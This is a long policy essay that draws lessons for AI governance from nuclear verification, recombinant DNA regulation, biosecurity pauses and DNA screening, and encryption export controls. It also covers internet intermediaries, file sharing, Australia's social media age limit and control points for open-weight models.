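*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that nuclear-style verification is no longer sufficient for AI. Pan and Cheng wrote soon after DeepSeek released a capable model that people could run on their own hardware, where nobody can detect misuse, and they conclude that billion-dollar companies no longer have a monopoly on powerful models. Their argument holds for models that have already been copied, but training the newest ones still takes large numbers of chips. Nuclear inspections also remain useful,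 because a terrorist who gets expert advice on building a bomb from a copied model still needs fissile material.

Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI developers and users according to how much each model adds to the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and giving credits to companies that help detect such weapons. The tax would give a developer a reason to restrict a dangerous model before release.

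Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI resembles nuclear technology in its potential for irreversible catastrophe but spreads much more easily, so traditional treaties may be too slow. Nuclear history supports this concern. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, 25 years after the first bomb, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out two more differences that would make frontier AI harder to control, even if inspectors could count every chip. Nuclear technology had little commercial value in the 1940s, so strict control cost the economy almost nothing, whereas businesses around the world already depend on AI. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to strike back after any attack, which makes a limit easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop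 giving a country an advantage.

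## Biotechnology as a precedent

Governments could control nuclear technology partly because bombs need scarce material and large plants. Genetic engineering needs neither. By 1973, a few biologists could use enzymes, bacteria and ordinary laboratory equipment to join DNA from different species and have the bacteria copy the result, a technique called recombinant DNA. No government could ration the ingredients, so control came to depend on the agencies that funded biologists' research, the journals that published it, the companies that supplied them and the colleagues who judged them.

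### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that her instructor feared the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and called Berg to object. Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later, after other researchers had moved genes for antibiotic resistance between bacteria, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy asked Berg for help.

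In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines.

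According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it. Complying required little of them, since the pause covered only some experiments and a meeting to review it was only months away. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique and could have gained most by ignoring the pause, had both signed the letter.

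### Matching safeguards to risk

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume with safeguards. The main principle in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

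| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful | Access for staff only; enclosed cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of harm to health or the environment | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
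| High | Possible severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

They thought some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including those with DNA from the most harmful microbes.

The weakened bacteria mattered most for small laboratories, which could get them from colleagues even if they couldn't afford airlocks. Biologists could breed strains that hardly survive outside a laboratory, and the participants agreed to share them freely. For some experiments, NIH later required strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment.

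Berg and colleagues wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more. This was a practical response to the Collingridge dilemma. Scientists accepted limits before they knew how serious the harms were, and their experiments under those limits supplied some of the missing evidence.

### Research money as enforcement

NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They applied to its own laboratories and to those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). A scientist who broke them could lose funding but would not face a fine or prison. Other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to follow the same guidelines.

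Accounts differ on whether private companies were forced to follow the NIH guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled them to comply. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, wrote at the time that most companies had complied voluntarily. Johnson's version is more convincing, because the FDA did not even announce that it intended to propose rules until December 1978. Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 but passed none. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them more easily. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that paid for most of the research had a conflict of interest in regulating it.

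Researchers competing to copy the insulin gene soon broke the guidelines. In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that they kept working with the copied genes after discovering the breach and only later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

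Boyer's new company, Genentech, found a legal way around the guidelines, which restricted work with natural human DNA because it might contain unknown viruses. Genentech had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, which also removed the hazard that the rule addressed. The company won the race to produce human insulin in 1978.

The United States could use its control over research funding to discipline scientists for work they did abroad. In 1980 an American researcher carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel. The Institute of Medicine's *Appendix B* (2014) notes that he was later censured for misleading regulators and barred from NIH funding. The penalty worked because he still wanted a career in the United States.

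NIH relaxed the guidelines several times from 1978 on. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, and a colleague had proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

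Yi attributes the relaxation partly to commercial pressure, but the safety record also supported it. Looking back after 50 years, Cambridge Day (2026) found no known public health crisis linked to the research. If strict containment alone had prevented one, accidents should have followed once NIH relaxed it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, also conclude that the early fears were greatly overstated. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can agree to be cautious, but not that such an agreement would contain a very dangerous and very profitable technique.

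NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would cover laboratory research with many kinds of biohazard, including natural microbes. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever paid for it. Institutions without NIH money would still comply only by choice. The public comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

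### The public and the city of Cambridge

Critics of Asilomar say that scientists kept the public out. The organizers considered but decided against inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of genetic research. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique three months earlier. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety. Yi argues that asking NIH to oversee the work left scientists in control of it.

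The narrow agenda helped the participants agree within four days. But some of the most serious violations of biology's rules later occurred in the two subjects that Baltimore had excluded.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier genetic experiments. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts.

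The council also set up a review board of seven residents, including a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard scientists on both sides, much like a jury. They unanimously recommended that the research continue under NIH's guidelines with some additions. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the mayor's proposal for a complete ban failed.

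The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which passed 9 to 0, made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones outside the agency's authority. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The city banned the most hazardous experiments and required each institution's safety committee to include a community member. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws.

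The ordinance did not drive the industry away. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and the official who chairs the city's biosafety committee thinks clear local rules helped attract the early ones, though the city's universities probably mattered more. The case shows that people without scientific training can examine a technical risk and reach a moderate decision. It also revealed a drawback of voluntary pauses. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that people took the scientists' restraint as proof that the work was dangerous.

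### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, took effect a month after Asilomar. It had 188 member states in 2025 but has never had inspectors. Imperiale and Casadevall say the lack of inspectors is partly because biological weapons programs are difficult to recognize. Trager adds that powerful countries considered these weapons less useful than their other weapons, so they cared less about detecting violations.

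The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work was hidden in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

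None of the pressures that restrained American biologists applied to these scientists. The state paid them, they did not need to publish, and their colleagues abroad did not know what they were doing. In June 1982, with the program well under way, NIH's advisory committee decided against adding a ban on recombinant weapons to its guidelines. Johnson reports that the committee thought the convention already covered such weapons.

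Matthew Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent from Asilomar and could have explained the threat. Meselson later led the scientists who traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak to the military site.

Trager still considers the convention useful, because scientists elsewhere cannot openly admit to working on such weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall add that nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another since 1975. Both points are reasonable, but the convention may deserve only part of the credit, because the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. Trager expects autonomous weapons to be harder to ban because states consider them more useful.

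Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement. Member states began discussing verification again in 2023. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance.

### Pauses on virus research

In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Trager notes that the Dutch team used relatively common techniques. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of the resulting papers, then changed its mind. The Dutch government made the lead researcher in Rotterdam obtain an export license before publishing. Both papers appeared in full in 2012. Journals and licensing officials could act only before publication,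 because nobody could withdraw the methods afterward.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for research that might make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. The measure halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review process.

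The Trump administration has since replaced review with a ban on funding the most dangerous work. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) says some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but the policy still works mainly through funding. Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy bars federal funding for work that makes a microbe or toxin more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. Scientists must attest that their projects do not involve such work, and a new independent board will review doubtful cases for all federal agencies. Projects that NIH flagged in June 2025 remain suspended until the agencies finish their own rules.

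*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026 and that experts fear it will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The policy doesn't stop an American company or a foreign government from paying for the same experiments. The 2025 executive order behind it also called for officials to develop a strategy on privately funded research.

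### The gene-edited babies

Gene editing became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Trager notes that some high schools now teach it. *Trust in Science* describes how scientists responded to CRISPR as they had to gene technology in the 1970s, with informal talks, then a published call for restraint, and then a conference. In 2015 an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the method was safe and had broad public support.

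In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Nearly all his colleagues condemned the experiment, and his university dismissed him. A Chinese court found that he and his collaborators had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

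The penalties may have deterred others, but they came after the girls were born with changes they could pass on to their children. He had used private money and worked in secret, so the people who might have stopped him learned about the experiment too late.

Since late 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year, a San Francisco startup, Preventive, announced it had raised $30 million for research on editing embryos. Preventive promised to establish safety first, but because it has private investors, it doesn't need NIH money to do the research.

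### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. Scientists may eventually be able to build bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognize these mirror bacteria and natural predators might be unable to eat them, so the bacteria could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists thought the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

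The group included researchers who had once hoped to build mirror cells. It asked other scientists not to build them and funders not to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that the danger was small. The group would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limits on research should be.

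The warning has no legal force, but it came when no laboratory could build a mirror bacterium and no company depended on one. This makes restraint easier than it was for flu researchers, who had to stop projects already under way. Cambridge Day lists mirror life and AI among the modern parallels to the city's 1976 debate.

### Screening DNA orders

Most biologists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These suppliers can check whether an order matches the DNA of a dangerous microbe and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which by its own estimate represents about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009.

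Trager points out that if only most companies screen, a malicious buyer can go to one that does not. Suppose that four in five companies screen and a buyer tries five at random. The chance of finding at least one that doesn't screen is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67,

or about two in three. Companies could improve the odds by reporting suspicious orders to one another. Screening can also fail where it exists. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at MIT tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised pieces of a dangerous virus, and 36 shipped them.

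The US government again tried to close the gap through research funding. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded scientists would have had to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for enforcing the requirement instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. The European Commission proposed binding rules for suppliers in December 2025. Trager wants mandatory rules worldwide, and expects machines that print DNA to become cheaper and more common. A laboratory with its own machine would not need to order DNA, so the manufacturer would have to build screening into the machine.

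AI has also made screening harder. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA that encodes them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the makers released an update that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned proteins.

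## The internet and encryption as a precedent

Encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, is the closest precedent for open AI models because both are computer programs, which work as soon as somebody copies them. A biologist, by contrast, still needs a laboratory to use a published method. In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Over the next two decades, governments still gained a great deal of power over what people do online, mostly by regulating the companies people rely on to do it.

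### Encryption as a munition

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but the State Department classified it as a munition, so exporting it required a license. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the department generally refused to allow exports with keys longer than 40 bits. The National Security Agency feared losing access to foreign communications, and the same concern may lie behind its reported 2026 request to pause AI cryptography research.

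An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess than a 40-bit key. In January 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. At that speed a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years, but campaigners who combined nearly 100,000 computers soon broke one in 22 hours and 15 minutes. A fixed limit on key length became outdated, much as a fixed limit on training compute would.

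The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that manufacturers often made only the weaker version of a product because they could sell it everywhere.

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Zimmermann claimed to be sharing it only with Americans, but it quickly spread around the world. US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case three years later without giving a reason. US export rules covered code on a disk but not the same code in a book, so in 1998 the company that had bought Zimmermann's business arranged for a Swiss firm to build its own version of PGP from a book.

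### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) asked manufacturers to put a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip, into telephones and other equipment. The chip would encrypt calls more strongly than the existing government standard, but the government would be able to decrypt them.

1. The chip encrypted each call with a key for that call.
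2. It encrypted the call's key with a second key, unique to the chip, and sent the result along with the chip's encrypted serial number.
3. Two separate custodians each held one part of the chip's unique key.
4. Police with a warrant recorded the call, decoded the serial number and took it to both custodians.
5. They combined the two parts, recovered the call's key and decrypted the recording.

Because the key was split, neither custodian could unlock a call alone. But the plan was voluntary, the government kept the encryption method secret, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could unlock. Companies objected most strongly to government agencies holding the keys.

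The administration then agreed to let private firms hold the keys and renamed the plan key recovery. In 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop the technology, though one member's chief executive later said some had joined only to avoid refusing the government outright. The plan also needed foreign partners. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key recovery, and the European Commission warned that it might put people off doing business online.

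### The Bernstein case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper about the program, though the department later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, so requiring a license to publish it meant licensing speech. Officials had no clear criteria for granting a license. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. Critics of the 2026 review of AI models make similar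 complaints.

The dissenting judge thought that most people want encryption code in order to use it, not to discuss it, and that exporting it was more like conduct than speech. The majority stressed that its ruling did not cover all software. The full court withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, other courts disagreed, and the outcome usually depended on whether the judges saw the code as expressive or functional.

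### Why the government gave up

On September 16, 1999, the administration abandoned most of the controls. Under the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Attorney General Janet Reno admitted in the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) that "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption". At the same briefing, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre denied that the White House had sacrificed security to please the industry. He said the Defense Department had written the first draft because it needed strong encryption more than anyone.

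The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into force in January and lifted most controls on open source code. A programmer could post such code publicly without a review after sending the government the web address or a copy. In October, another rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) removed a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and other allies.

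To find out why the key escrow plan had failed, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who took part in the dispute. Most of them thought the industry's argument that it would lose foreign customers had mattered most. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called PGP "background noise" and recalled that the court cases were never presented as important in policy papers for the president. But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the courts had mattered most. The sample is small, and the interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. The study also explains why the government dropped key escrow, which is not quite the same as why it later relaxed the export rules.

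The availability of foreign encryption products made the industry's argument believable. A trade group counted 143 of them in 1993, and a university study in 1999 found more than 800, of which at least 167 used strong encryption. Supporters of the controls replied that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised. Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the NSA, thinks nobody examined the industry's claim closely. But officials accepted it, and in 1999 they gave foreign competition as a main reason for relaxing the controls.

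Copying alone probably mattered less than commerce. PGP showed that the government could not recall a program, but it was so hard to use that most people never tried it. Intelligence officials were much more worried about strong encryption in popular commercial products. The courts may have had more influence on the rule for open source code, which was the subject of Bernstein's case. Officials added that rule after industry and privacy groups criticized an earlier draft. American AI companies can now argue about Chinese open-weight models much as software companies argued about foreign encryption, and they are likely to persuade officials for the same reason.

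The export controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, but they also created security weaknesses that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys that the old rules had required.

Governments have since tried to control other software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added hacking tools to its control list. Scher considers this the closest precedent for international export controls on a category of software. Security researchers protested that the new rule would keep them from telling one another about security flaws, and the group narrowed it in 2017.

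The NSA also found ways around encryption. It did not need to break the encryption on an email if the company that delivered it kept a readable copy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about PRISM, a program that collected emails, photographs and other files from large internet companies. PRISM had contributed to more than 77,000 intelligence reports.

### Control through intermediaries

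In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a cofounder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather," and added that they had no effective means of enforcement.

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* that a government seldom needs to reach the person who publishes or downloads something, because it can put pressure on an intermediary with staff and money inside the country, such as an internet provider, a search engine or a payment company.

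In 2000 two French groups sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, which French law forbade. Yahoo said it could not tell where its visitors were. Three experts advised the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French visitors from their network addresses, and nearly 90 percent if it also asked people where they lived. The court considered that good enough and ordered Yahoo to block them or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo, which had a subsidiary in France, banned the items for everyone in January 2001, so the French law also changed what Americans could buy on the site. The company continued to fight the order in American courts.

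Payment companies are powerful intermediaries because few online sellers can do without them. In 2005 the main credit card companies agreed with American officials to stop handling payments for illegal online cigarette sales. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal cut off donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks later said the blockade had cost it 95 percent of its revenue. DataCell, which processed donations for WikiLeaks, sued Visa's partner in Iceland but did not win in the country's Supreme Court until April 2013.

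### China's filtering

China uses intermediaries more thoroughly than any democracy. Its internet connects to the rest of the world through a few gateways, where equipment blocks forbidden addresses, gives false answers to requests for banned sites and cuts off suspicious connections. Chinese platforms are responsible for what their users post, so they employ their own censors, and they must verify users' identities. App stores have to cooperate as well. People use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the filters, and in 2017 Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese store.

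Skilled and determined people still get through the filters, but most people do not try. In a study published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to a tool for bypassing the filters. Even with free access, nearly half of the students never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites unless the researchers encouraged them to.

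The intermediaries that block information can also identify people who share it. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending a government order to a foreign website. Yahoo had given the police information about his email account.

### File sharing

Record companies faced the problem of copied files more directly than any government. Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers but kept a central index of who had which song. A court could order Napster to control the index, and the service shut down in 2001. Grokster and other successors worked without a central index. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that their makers could still be liable if they encouraged illegal copying, and Grokster closed too. BitTorrent, a file-sharing method that needs no central company, survived.

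The industry also took legal action against roughly 35,000 individuals, with little visible effect on file sharing. Legal services that were as convenient as piracy, beginning with Apple's music store in 2003 and later Spotify, did more to win listeners back. Most people stopped looking for copied songs, although nobody had recalled them. The recovery was slow, and American revenue from recorded music fell by about half between 1999 and 2014.

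### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms can be fined up to about 50 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-December the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

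The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents shortly before or around when the law took effect, and again three months later. The table gives some results from its *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| Measure | At the start | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who said most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
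| Children using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reported that use fell by only five percentage points. The law bans accounts, but children can watch videos on some platforms without one.

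Of the children who still had accounts, 50.2 percent said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2 percent said it had misjudged their age, and 37.1 percent had listed themselves as 16 or older. Few had used a VPN or had help from a parent. In March, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) had already criticized some platforms for letting children repeat the same age check until they passed.

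These results suggest weak effort by the platforms more than clever evasion by children. But children had little need to evade the checks cleverly, and more of them might turn to VPNs if the checks became stricter. Two months later, Greenhalgh reported in *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban* that 85 percent of 1,500 Australians surveyed, aged 13 to 15, said they used social media daily. According to Internet Retailing, the government plans to raise the penalties and give the regulator more power to demand information from platforms. Stricter checks would also affect adults, who might have to scan their faces or show identity documents to prove their age.

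### The privatized network and the naming system

The American public paid for much of the early internet but kept no ownership stake in it. The Defense Department funded the first network, and from the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for NSFNET, a long-distance network that linked universities. According to a history by several of the internet's designers, NSF spent $200 million on the program between 1986 and 1995. NSF's rules kept most commercial traffic off the network. As demand grew, NSF encouraged private carriers to take over, and it shut down its main network in April 1995.

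The public gained a fast-growing industry and the taxes it paid, but the government took no shares in the new carriers and did not require them to connect with one another on equal terms. It also gave up most of the income from domain names. In 1995 NSF allowed its contractor Network Solutions to charge $50 a year for each name, with 30 percent set aside until 1998 for a fund to support the internet. In 2000 VeriSign agreed to buy Network Solutions for about $21 billion in stock, and the public had no stake in the sale. Governments that now subsidize AI data centers could ask for shares or guaranteed public access before they pay, when they have the most bargaining power.

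The government kept control of the internet's naming system for longer. One master file lists the operators of every address ending, such as .com or .fr, so whoever controls the file could in principle cut off a whole country's addresses. From 1998 a California nonprofit, ICANN, managed the system under a contract with the Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the file. On October 1, 2016, the government let the contract expire. ICANN now answers to companies, technical experts, governments and civil society groups.

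Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents warned that authoritarian governments would gain influence over the internet. The administration had anticipated this by refusing to hand its role to any government or intergovernmental body. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's internet domains, such as .ru. ICANN refused because it considered itself bound to stay neutral. A body like this can keep a shared system running without favoring any country, but a similar body that kept a register of AI chips might also be reluctant to cut off a country that broke the rules.

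### Hosts of open-weight models

Governments and record companies could not recall encryption programs or copied songs. They could still influence how most people used the internet, through companies that could block, charge or identify their customers. This control weakened privacy and free speech, even in democracies. Open-weight AI models also depend on intermediaries.

| Intermediary | What a government could require | Who could get around it |
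|---|---|---|
| Download sites, such as Hugging Face | Remove a model or check who downloads it | Anyone with a copy or a file-sharing link |
| Companies that run models for customers | Refuse to run a model, verify customers, look for misuse | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Programs for running models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio | Block certain models | Anyone who uses another program |
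| App stores and payment companies | Refuse products built on a banned model | Anyone who uses the model directly |

Download sites are the most obvious place to start, but Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and many are altered copies of other models. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models designed to depict real people, partly under pressure from payment companies. In July the news outlet 404 Media reported that users had then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Developers can also release models without a download site, as Mistral did in December 2023 when it first released Mixtral through a BitTorrent link.

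Companies that run models for customers are a stronger control point, at least for the largest models. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, but Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialized processors, so most of its users depend on a company that a government can find and regulate. This difference weakens the comparison between model weights and encryption software, which people who consider AI impossible to control often make. Governments lose this advantage as smaller models acquire the same abilities. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

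A government could instead require chips to run only approved models. Scher compares this to digital rights management, the locks that companies put on films, music and software, and notes its poor record. A lock on a chip would also have to detect altered versions of forbidden models.

Control through intermediaries would work best on businesses and casual users. A company like Airbnb would probably stop using a Chinese model if the law required it, because it has too much to lose. An intelligence service or a criminal group with its own hardware and a saved copy of the model would hardly be affected. Even a company that wanted to obey might struggle to find every copy inside the software it buys.

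Whether partial control is enough depends on the harm. A rule that stopped nine in ten people from using a model to make fake sexual images of their classmates would prevent most of the abuse. But if a model could help terrorists make a deadly virus, stopping nine in ten of them might still leave one who could start a pandemic.
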